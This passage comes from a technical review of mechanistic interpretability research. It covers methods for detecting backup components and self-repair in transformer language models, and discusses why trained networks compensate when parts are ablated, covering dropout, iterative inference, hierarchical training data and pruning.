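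GradDrop disrupts this cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. If $\hat I_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked and the model has $L$ layers, the final score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat I_\ell|$$

averaged over pairs of prompts. Blocking a layer has the same effect on the estimate as freezing it, so one of the terms leaves out that layer's compensation. The extra cost is one backward pass per layer. The full method, called AtP\*, also recalculates attention weights to avoid errors from softmax.

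Kramár and colleagues expected GradDrop to correct only partly for self-repair. For example, suppose a component in layer 8 of a 12-layer model has a direct effect of 1, and a head in layer 10 fully compensates for its loss. The estimated effect is 1 with layer 10 blocked and 0 with any other layer blocked. GradDrop divides the total by 11, giving about 0.09. This is enough to detect the component, but it is far below the direct effect.

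In Pythia-12B, the correction helped most with three neurons that the ordinary estimate had ranked much too low. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with later components cancelling their output. The benefit shrank when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tended to depend on the prompt.

GradDrop is poorly suited to finding dormant backups. It leaves every layer it blocks at its original output, so the name movers still suppress the backups. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, GradDrop's top eight heads included none of the known backups. When they computed its scores before and after removing the name movers and ranked heads by the difference, the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.938. A gradient method can therefore find backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation if it uses the same before-and-after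 comparison.

### Damaging a clean run and restoring a damaged one

Another approach combines the two directions of activation patching. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits in terms of three kinds of connection. In an AND gate, a component needs all its inputs; in an OR gate, any one is enough; and in an ADDER gate, each contributes separately.

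They built all three in a toy transformer with two attention heads. If $x$ is the sum of the heads' outputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the gates are

$$\text{AND} = \text{ReLU}(x-1), \quad \text{OR} = 1-\text{ReLU}(1-x), \quad \text{ADDER} = \text{ReLU}(x)$$

Each head outputs 1, except that the second head outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate. The table shows the effect of changing the first head:

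| Gate | Output when intact | After damaging the first head | After restoring only the first head |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Every gate outputs 0 when both heads are damaged. Damaging one input of an OR gate in a clean run has no effect, but restoring either input in a fully damaged run raises the output from 0 to 1. Restoring one input at a time therefore reveals both branches of an OR gate but misses those of an AND gate, whose output stays at 0 until both inputs are restored.

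Some search methods that only damage clean runs still find one branch of an OR gate. They damage the first input and, because the output doesn't change, leave it damaged. The second input then appears essential. Reversing the order would select the other branch, so the resulting circuit depends partly on which input is tested first. Gradient methods can miss both branches, because the gradient is zero while both inputs are working.

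Chen and colleagues propose running a search in both directions, which takes roughly twice the computation. Connections found only by damaging clean runs count as AND, those found only by restoring damaged runs count as OR, and those found both ways count as ADDER. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some ADDER connections will be mislabelled, so the researchers had both searches keep the same number.

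They applied this approach to three search methods on three tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI. Removing the combined circuits reduced performance more than removing equally large circuits found by damaging clean runs alone. The combined circuits also varied less between repeated searches. In the IOI task, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

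The combined circuits were about as faithful as the ordinary ones, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the practical advantage of the combined circuits hard to demonstrate. The combined circuits were more complete, meaning that removing one leaves less of the mechanism in the model.

An OR gate describes two inputs that carry the same information at the same time, but some backups do not work this way. A dormant attention head may output little of the answer until the main heads are removed. Restoring it inserts its output from the clean run, when it was still dormant, so the damaged run may hardly improve. The backup in Gong and colleagues' toy model would be easier to find by restoration because its output is always 1 and only its influence on the logits changes.

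### Searching over sets of components

Conditional co-ablation requires the researcher to know part of the circuit already. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method that works without this knowledge. It patches many different sets of components and learns which components make a set's removal most damaging.

Part of the method is to freeze some downstream components while patching a set of components. Patching GPT-2 small's name movers as a group lowered the IOI logit difference by only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backup heads. With those downstream components frozen, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. The name movers then had the larger effect, as expected from the heads' roles in the intact model.

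The other part is choosing the sets. Testing every possible combination would be impossible, so the search algorithm, JuntaLearner, gives each component an adjustable score and repeats the following steps:

1. Add random noise to the scores and select the $k$ components with the highest totals.
2. Replace their outputs with those from an altered prompt and measure the fall in the logit difference.
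3. Use gradients to raise the scores of components that make the selected sets more damaging.

The set size $k$ shrinks during training, and for GPT-2 small it went from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and then 1. A large set may contain both a main component and its backup, so patching the whole set can reveal an effect that single ablations miss. Smaller sets then help distinguish the components that matter from others that happened to be selected with them. The final ranking comes from the gradients accumulated over the whole run.

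Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much removing the highest-ranked heads damaged the task, how well the model performed with only those heads intact, and how much more the removal damaged the task than it damaged other tasks on average. All three scores give extra weight to small circuits.

| Ranking method | Damage when removed | Performance of circuit alone | Damage minus side effects |
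|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Single-head ablation | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

Matryoshka Attribution also learns its ranking, but by patching everything outside the circuit. The tuned results have an advantage because they use the settings that scored highest for each task and measure. With one default setting per model, JuntaLearner was only slightly better than ablating heads one at a time when the single-head ranking put the most helpful heads first and the harmful ones last.

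Comparisons between settings are better evidence that testing sets of heads helps. Starting with large sets and shrinking them was estimated to improve all three measures in all three models, compared with testing single heads throughout.

Freezing helped much less. It lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama, and in Qwen3 it reduced side effects but worsened the other two measures. None of the default settings use it. These results are consistent with the IOI example, because the final tests let every remaining component respond. A ranking based on what heads do when nothing can compensate may poorly predict which heads a researcher must remove to stop a behaviour.

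The search takes the same number of training steps regardless of how many components the model has. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for testing every head separately. But on the two smaller models, the search was 2 to 8 times slower than separate testing. The resulting ranking doesn't show which components are backups or what they back up, so finding this out would require further tests.

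### Redundancy and parameter decomposition

The methods above look for whole heads or neurons, or for the connections between them. Parameter decomposition instead splits a model's weight matrices into simple parts, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. Training minimizes the number of parts needed to reproduce the model's output on each prompt. If two mechanisms do the same job, one may be enough, so the decomposition may discard the other.

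In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) tested for this problem in a version of the method that decomposes only the parts needed for chosen inputs. This version leaves the rest of each weight matrix as a single remainder, so a redundant mechanism can end up there unexamined.

Their test removes each identified part twice, once from the full model and once from a reduced model containing only the active parts. If the parts left out of the reduced model include a backup, the removal should damage the full model little and the reduced model more. The researchers looked for parts whose removal increased the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the reduced model.

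As a check, they trained a small transformer to copy a number, randomly disabling each of its two attention layers during training but never both at once, so each layer had to learn the task. The decomposition missed many of the redundant parts, and the test detected this.

They then tested decompositions of two language models. They found preliminary evidence of missing redundant mechanisms in a decomposition for CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, but none in a decomposition for completing "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". However, the test is reliable only when the full model compensates almost completely, so it can assess only a small fraction of the parts and may miss partial backups.

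This matters for unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge or a capability from a model. A researcher could delete every part in the decomposition that produces a fact, yet leave a second mechanism in the remainder that also produces it. If the identified parts reproduce the original behaviour, they are sufficient for it, but other parts may be able to produce it too.

Removing a few specific parts from a 12-layer model suppressed either the numpy or the pandas completion and left the model's predictions on other text almost unchanged. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe these short memorised sequences as a relatively easy target. For a broader capability, a researcher would need to test the full edited model and look again for mechanisms that became important after the deletion.

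### Comparison of the methods

| Method | What the researcher supplies | Main cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | Prompts and a primary set | Two runs per candidate | Results depend on the primary set |
| GradDrop | Pairs of prompts | One backward pass per layer | Misses dormant backups |
| Patching in both directions | Pairs of prompts | About twice an ordinary search | May miss backups that change their own output |
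| JuntaLearner | Pairs of prompts | A fixed number of training steps | Does not separate backups from main components |
| Redundancy test for parameter decomposition | A completed decomposition | Two ablations per part | Detects only nearly complete compensation |

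## What compensation shows about redundancy in trained networks

When a language model still performs well after a researcher ablates one of its parts, calling that part redundant can mean at least three different things. The evidence on compensation mainly supports one of them.

### Three meanings of redundancy

A network may contain duplicates, which do the same job at the same time; different parts that can do the same job, even if they usually do other work; or spares, which stay idle until another part fails. Biologists use the word degeneracy for structurally different elements that perform the same function, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applies the idea to transformers.

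Duplicate components alone do not produce compensation. Suppose two heads each add 0.5 to the logit of "Mary", and neither head's output depends on the other's. Ablating one lowers the logit by 0.5, which is its full direct effect, so self-repair is zero. The model may still predict "Mary" because the remaining head contributes enough, but that head's contribution is still 0.5.

Only takeover, in which a later component supplies more of the answer itself, shows that another part can do the lost component's job. Some compensation involves no redundancy. No part takes over the lost function when the final normalisation scales up what remains, or when a later component stops suppressing the answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes the second case as the release of an opposition already present in the intact model.

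Takeover could in principle come from idle spares, but the best-studied backup heads are not idle. They already contribute to the IOI task in the intact model, and they sometimes move names on ordinary text. Gong and colleagues also scaled down the outputs of GPT-2 small's three name movers in steps and measured how the eight known backup heads responded on average:

| Name-mover output removed | Increase in backup output size | Further fall in logit difference when a backup is ablated |
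|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 3.8% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 7.7% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 11.4% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 15.0% | 0.104 |

Completely removing the name movers makes the backup heads' outputs only 15% larger than in the intact model. Both measures rise steadily, while the outputs of randomly chosen heads hardly change. An average could hide one or two heads that do switch on, but as a group the backup heads behave like active parts that can do more of a shared job.

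### How well one head can replace another

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, tested directly whether one head can do another's job. They removed a head and then turned another head in the same layer up or down, looking for the strength that best restored the model's original output. If $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the change in the output after the removal and $D_{\text{best}}$ is the change that remains after this adjustment, then

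$$\text{substitutability} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{best}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

In the Qwen2.5 family of language models, the best substitute for a head undid 27% of the damage on average at 1.5 billion parameters, 32% at 3 billion, 37% at 7 billion and 44% at 14 billion. The figure also rose with model size, from 16% to 27%, when the researchers allowed only two candidates for each head, so it did not rise only because larger models have more heads to choose from. Heads in these models can therefore partly replace one another, but even the best substitute usually leaves more than half of the damage.

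These percentages overstate how interchangeable the heads are, because the researchers used the original output to choose the substitute and its strength separately for each input. In an image-recognition transformer, the best substitute undid 37% of the damage, but adjusting a head chosen at random or by a simple rule still undid about 20% to 26%. Much of the recovery therefore came from being able to adjust a head's strength, regardless of which head it was.

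The image experiments also suggest that heads do not have fixed backups. Similarity between two heads' weights, outputs or attention patterns had almost no correlation with how well one could replace the other. With five candidates available, the substitute that most often worked best for a given head did so on only 31% of images, close to what random choice would produce. Slightly changing an image's colours left the best substitute the same 83% of the time, so the choice depended on the image and was not just noise, as one would expect if different parts can do the same job under different conditions.

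### Dropout

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout led GPT-2 small to develop backup heads, since a network that relies on one part will often fail when dropout disables that part during training. Vigouroux and Sharkey showed that a strong form of dropout can create redundancy, using a toy transformer in which each attention layer had to learn the whole task.

Language models can develop compensation even without dropout. McGrath and colleagues found strong compensation in a Chinchilla model trained with neither dropout nor random layer skipping. Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, also compensate.

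McGrath and colleagues show that self-repair doesn't require dropout, which they say disproves the dropout hypothesis. But dropout may still have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Settling that would require training the same model with and without dropout and comparing how much self-repair each version shows.

One kind of compensation has the opposite association with dropout. Patrawala and colleagues studied a correction between neighbouring layers that is absent in GPT-2 and Phi, and they suggest that the dropout in GPT-2 and Phi-3 may be responsible. Since only two families lack the correction, another difference in design or training could equally explain its absence.

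### Accidental damage and by-products

Layers are never ablated in ordinary use, so it is unclear why a model would devote parameters to self-repair. McGrath and colleagues suggest that it may help during training. If an update occasionally broke part of the network, a model that could compensate for the damage would have an advantage. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture.

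The idea could explain why Chinchilla compensates without artificial dropout, but no direct evidence supports it. Researchers could test it by searching saved versions of a model for parts that an update had damaged, then checking whether other parts became better at compensating afterwards. Showing only that compensation grows during training would not favor this idea over others, because every explanation that involves learning predicts such growth. McGrath and colleagues also mention a possible alternative, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, but they do not explain how it would produce compensation.

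Compensation is less puzzling if it is a by-product of something useful. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose. They became more cautious after finding that normalisation accounts for some of the effect, and warn that other cases may also be side effects of putting a model into a state it never normally reaches.

The correction between neighbouring layers also seems to arise from ordinary computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted how many times a layer partly reversed the one before it at each token. The average was 12.4 for a line break and 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text, also had high counts, and every 1,000 tokens of preceding text added about one more correction. This suggests that correction helps the model use context. If so, any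 compensation it produces after an ablation is a side effect.

### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda favor iterative inference as a framework for self-repair, though they present it as speculative. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a rough guess at the next token and many components reduce its remaining error, so a later layer can correct error that an earlier one left.

On this view, the name movers and backup heads in GPT-2 small all respond to the same signal, which indicates that a name needs copying. The first head to respond inhibits the others, so a later head can copy the name after an ablation without having a special role as a backup.

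Rushing and Nanda looked for this kind of inhibition by adding a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads, then running the model again. They found "self-repressing" heads, whose direct effect fell when their own output was already present. For head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium, the fall was proportional to how much of its output they added. If the hypothesis is right, a later head should behave this way when an earlier one has already done the same job.

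Other heads were self-reinforcing: adding their own output made them contribute more. Some heads showed both patterns. If an earlier head's output made a later head contribute more, ablating the earlier head would reduce the later one's contribution and make the damage worse. The experiment therefore shows that inhibition that could produce compensation exists, but not that it is typical.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, provide broader evidence that later layers refine a prediction. They applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer of Llama 3.1 70B to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. From about the middle of the network on, these predictions moved steadily closer to the final one.

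They also skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers added or on predictions for later tokens. But these layers mattered about as much for the current prediction as earlier ones did, so they seem to improve that prediction largely independently of each other. Most of the main results come from ten maths problems, though tests on other Llama and Qwen models support them.

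Iterative inference predicts self-repair only if later layers respond to the error that remains. If each layer makes its own improvement regardless of what the others have done, later layers will not compensate for a skipped one. Csordás and colleagues found only weak dependence between later layers, which seems to count against such a response but is compatible with the strong repair in Chinchilla. They measured how much a layer's whole output vector changed, and a small change in that vector can greatly affect a single logit. However, their results do not show that later layers correct for missing ones.

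Rushing and Nanda also give evidence against the iterative inference hypothesis, including their informal observation that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI task depend on several earlier steps, which a model could not easily repeat in every layer. They suggest that some tasks are so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, while others are too complex or resource-intensive for many layers to perform. If so, the hypothesis describes only some of a model's heads.

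Induction may depend less on a few dedicated heads than those observations suggest. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used only the weights of GPT-2 small to measure how well the directions each head writes match the directions later heads read. These matches divided most heads into five groups, one of which contained all five known induction heads and 25 others. Wang measured copying by giving the model repeated sequences of random tokens and recording how much better it predicted them the second time.

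| Ablated heads | Copying ability lost |
|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| Whole group of 30 | 94.7% |
| 30 random heads from the same layers (median) | 1.9% |

Wang repeated the group ablation in six models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, and obtained similar results. In GPT-2 small, over a third of the copying ability survived ablation of the five induction heads, and most of this depended on the other 25 heads in the group. Wang concludes that these 25 heads contain redundant machinery, although each has almost no effect when ablated alone. They must support some copying that bypasses the five induction heads. These figures do not show whether the 25 heads already did so in the intact model or started only after the ablation.

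### Structure in the training data

Compensation may also develop because the training data contain several separate clues to the same thing. For example, many parts of a news report may indicate that it is about football, and the topic helps to predict words throughout the report. Rohweder and colleagues argue that models develop the Hydra effect because of this hierarchical structure, in which a hidden property of the whole text shapes its smaller parts.

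Their argument starts from how an ideal predictor would combine the clues. Let $z$ be the hidden property and $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ the parts of the text. If the parts are independent once $z$ is known, then

$$\log p(z \mid x_1,\ldots,x_m) = \log p(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i(z,x_i) - \log p(x_1,\ldots,x_m)$$

where $e_i$ is the evidence from part $i$. Each part adds its own term, so different components can specialise in different clues. Additional evidence also has diminishing returns. Suppose the topic is equally likely to be football or not, and each of two clues adds 2 to the log-odds in favour of football. With both clues the probability is 98%, and with only one it is still 88%. Removing a component that reads one clue would then do little damage.

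Rohweder and colleagues turn this into a theorem by assuming that components interfere little with one another's learning and that the correct token's score has diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, removing one of the specialised components leaves the correct token's average score at least as high as before. Most measurements don't support a result this strong, because real models usually repair only part of the loss. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect some compensation, but it is less useful for predicting how much.

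Their experiments suggest that compensation depends partly on the training data. The small transformers trained on unlinked segments met the theorem's conditions on learning and diminishing returns, yet showed almost no compensation when heads were ablated, so those conditions are not enough to produce it.

The researchers then trained larger, otherwise identical models on two kinds of artificial text. In one, each token depended only on a fixed number of preceding tokens. In the other, a grammar divided documents into sections and sentences, then into subjects, verbs and objects, with different common words in each document. The model trained on the fixed-context text developed no compensation, while the one trained on the grammar developed more than OLMo-1B, a language model trained on natural text. Compensation moved from the deeper layers to the middle ones during training, as it did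 in OLMo-1B.

These comparisons are the strongest evidence for any of the proposed origins, because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect. They may not isolate hierarchy, though, because the grammar also makes distant text useful for prediction, whereas in the simpler process only the last few tokens help. Long-range clues without any hierarchy might produce the same result. In the larger models, the increase in the next layer's influence could also come from reduced suppression rather than takeover.

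### Pruning and ensembles

Well before anyone measured self-repair in language models, researchers knew that neural networks could lose many of their parts and still work. In 2016, Veit and colleagues studied residual networks for image recognition, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum, as in a transformer. They removed layers from trained networks and found that the layers often did not depend on one another, according to McGrath and colleagues.

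Information in a residual network can pass through each layer or go around it. A network with three layers therefore has $2^3 = 8$ possible paths, and removing one layer leaves four. Veit and colleagues found that the most effective paths were short, and concluded that the network behaved like an ensemble, a collection of shallower networks whose outputs are combined. An ensemble can withstand the loss of a member even if the other members don't change, so robustness to ablation is not, by itself, evidence of compensation.

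Two studies of attention heads reached a similar conclusion in 2019. Michel and colleagues zeroed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little. Voita and colleagues trained a model to switch off its dispensable heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* summarises both studies as showing that a majority of heads can be removed without catastrophic loss.

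Ablating heads provides different evidence about redundancy depending on whether the network is trained further. Without further training, ablation tests what the existing network can do without a head. If training continues while heads are switched off, the remaining heads can learn new functions. Good performance then shows that fewer heads are enough for the task, but not that the removed heads were unused or that the remaining heads could already replace them.

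The heads with the smallest individual effects do not necessarily form the best group to remove. Chen, Li and colleagues tested every way of keeping six of the 12 heads in the last layer of an image-recognition transformer. With the best six, the model gave its original answer on 99.6% of images, compared with 95.8% when they kept the six heads with the highest individual importance scores.

### Robustness to noisy input

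Text often contains spelling mistakes, missing words and irrelevant sentences. If models learn to cope with such noise by using several clues at once, they might also cope when a researcher removes a component that detects one of those clues.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) found that models can recover from damaged input without seeing any in training. Garg and Beck trained small attention-only transformers on clean number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers. The larger, ten-layer model still predicted the next number correctly half the time with 40% of the positions corrupted. Further training on sequences with half their positions corrupted raised the tolerated corruption level to 90%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean sequences.

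The same number pattern appears many times in each sequence, so a model that uses every occurrence still has evidence when some numbers are wrong. These repetitions resemble the overlapping clues in Rohweder and colleagues' account. This kind of robustness therefore does not require noise in the training data, although noise can clearly strengthen it.

Garg and Beck also tested whether recovery depended on particular heads. They ablated four, six or all eight heads in a single layer of the larger model, and accuracy on corrupted sequences, averaged over the layers they tested, stayed close to its previous level. The average could hide one layer that matters a lot, but most layers were evidently not essential.

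The link to self-repair remains indirect, and Garg and Beck call the two problems "related but distinct". When the input is damaged, every component still works, so the same head can read an undamaged position, whereas ablating the head means another component has to do the reading. A more direct test would be to ablate components in the models before and after training on corrupted sequences. If that training also reduced the damage from ablation, noisy text would become a much more plausible cause of self-repair.

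### Why a small effect does not mean a wasted part

Ablating a component can have a small effect because the work is spread over many components. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested how well two language models matched people's judgments of the meanings of ambiguous words. Ablating attention heads reduced the match about 30 times more in the model with 14 million parameters than in the one with 410 million. The paper suggests that heads in the larger model may overlap in function. But the larger model has 16 times as many heads, so even without overlap, dividing the same work equally among them would make each head's share 16 times smaller.

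The way researchers score a model can also make active parts look redundant. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models answer questions about images that conflict with general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer based on general knowledge. Ablating all of them changed some of the model's answers, but for 85.5% of those answers, ablating any one head alone would not have been enough. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and a single head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

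The paper describes this as redundancy, but ablating individual heads still lowered the preferred answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Suppose an answer leads by 3 logits and each of five heads contributes 1 logit to that lead. Ablating one head leaves the answer unchanged, while ablating four reverses it. All five heads are active, and none replaces another. Counting only changed answers would miss each head's contribution.

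A part that contributes little on one set of inputs may be important on others, as the backup heads' other functions suggest. This weakens the argument that compensation wastes parameters, because a head that can take over a function may already be useful for something else.

To test whether overlap between attention heads makes a model worse, Chen, Li and colleagues trained three GPT-2-style models with the same number of parameters but different numbers of heads. As the average substitutability rose from 0.20 to 0.26, the prediction loss rose from 3.571 to 3.578. The difference is very small, and changing the number of heads also changes what each head can compute, so the result does not show that overlap makes a model worse.

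A small ablation effect is not enough to show that a component is wasted. A researcher would also need to remove the component permanently, test the model on the full range of inputs it has to handle, and check that the component does not act as a backup when other components are removed. Even a component shown to be wasted in this way might have been useful earlier in training.
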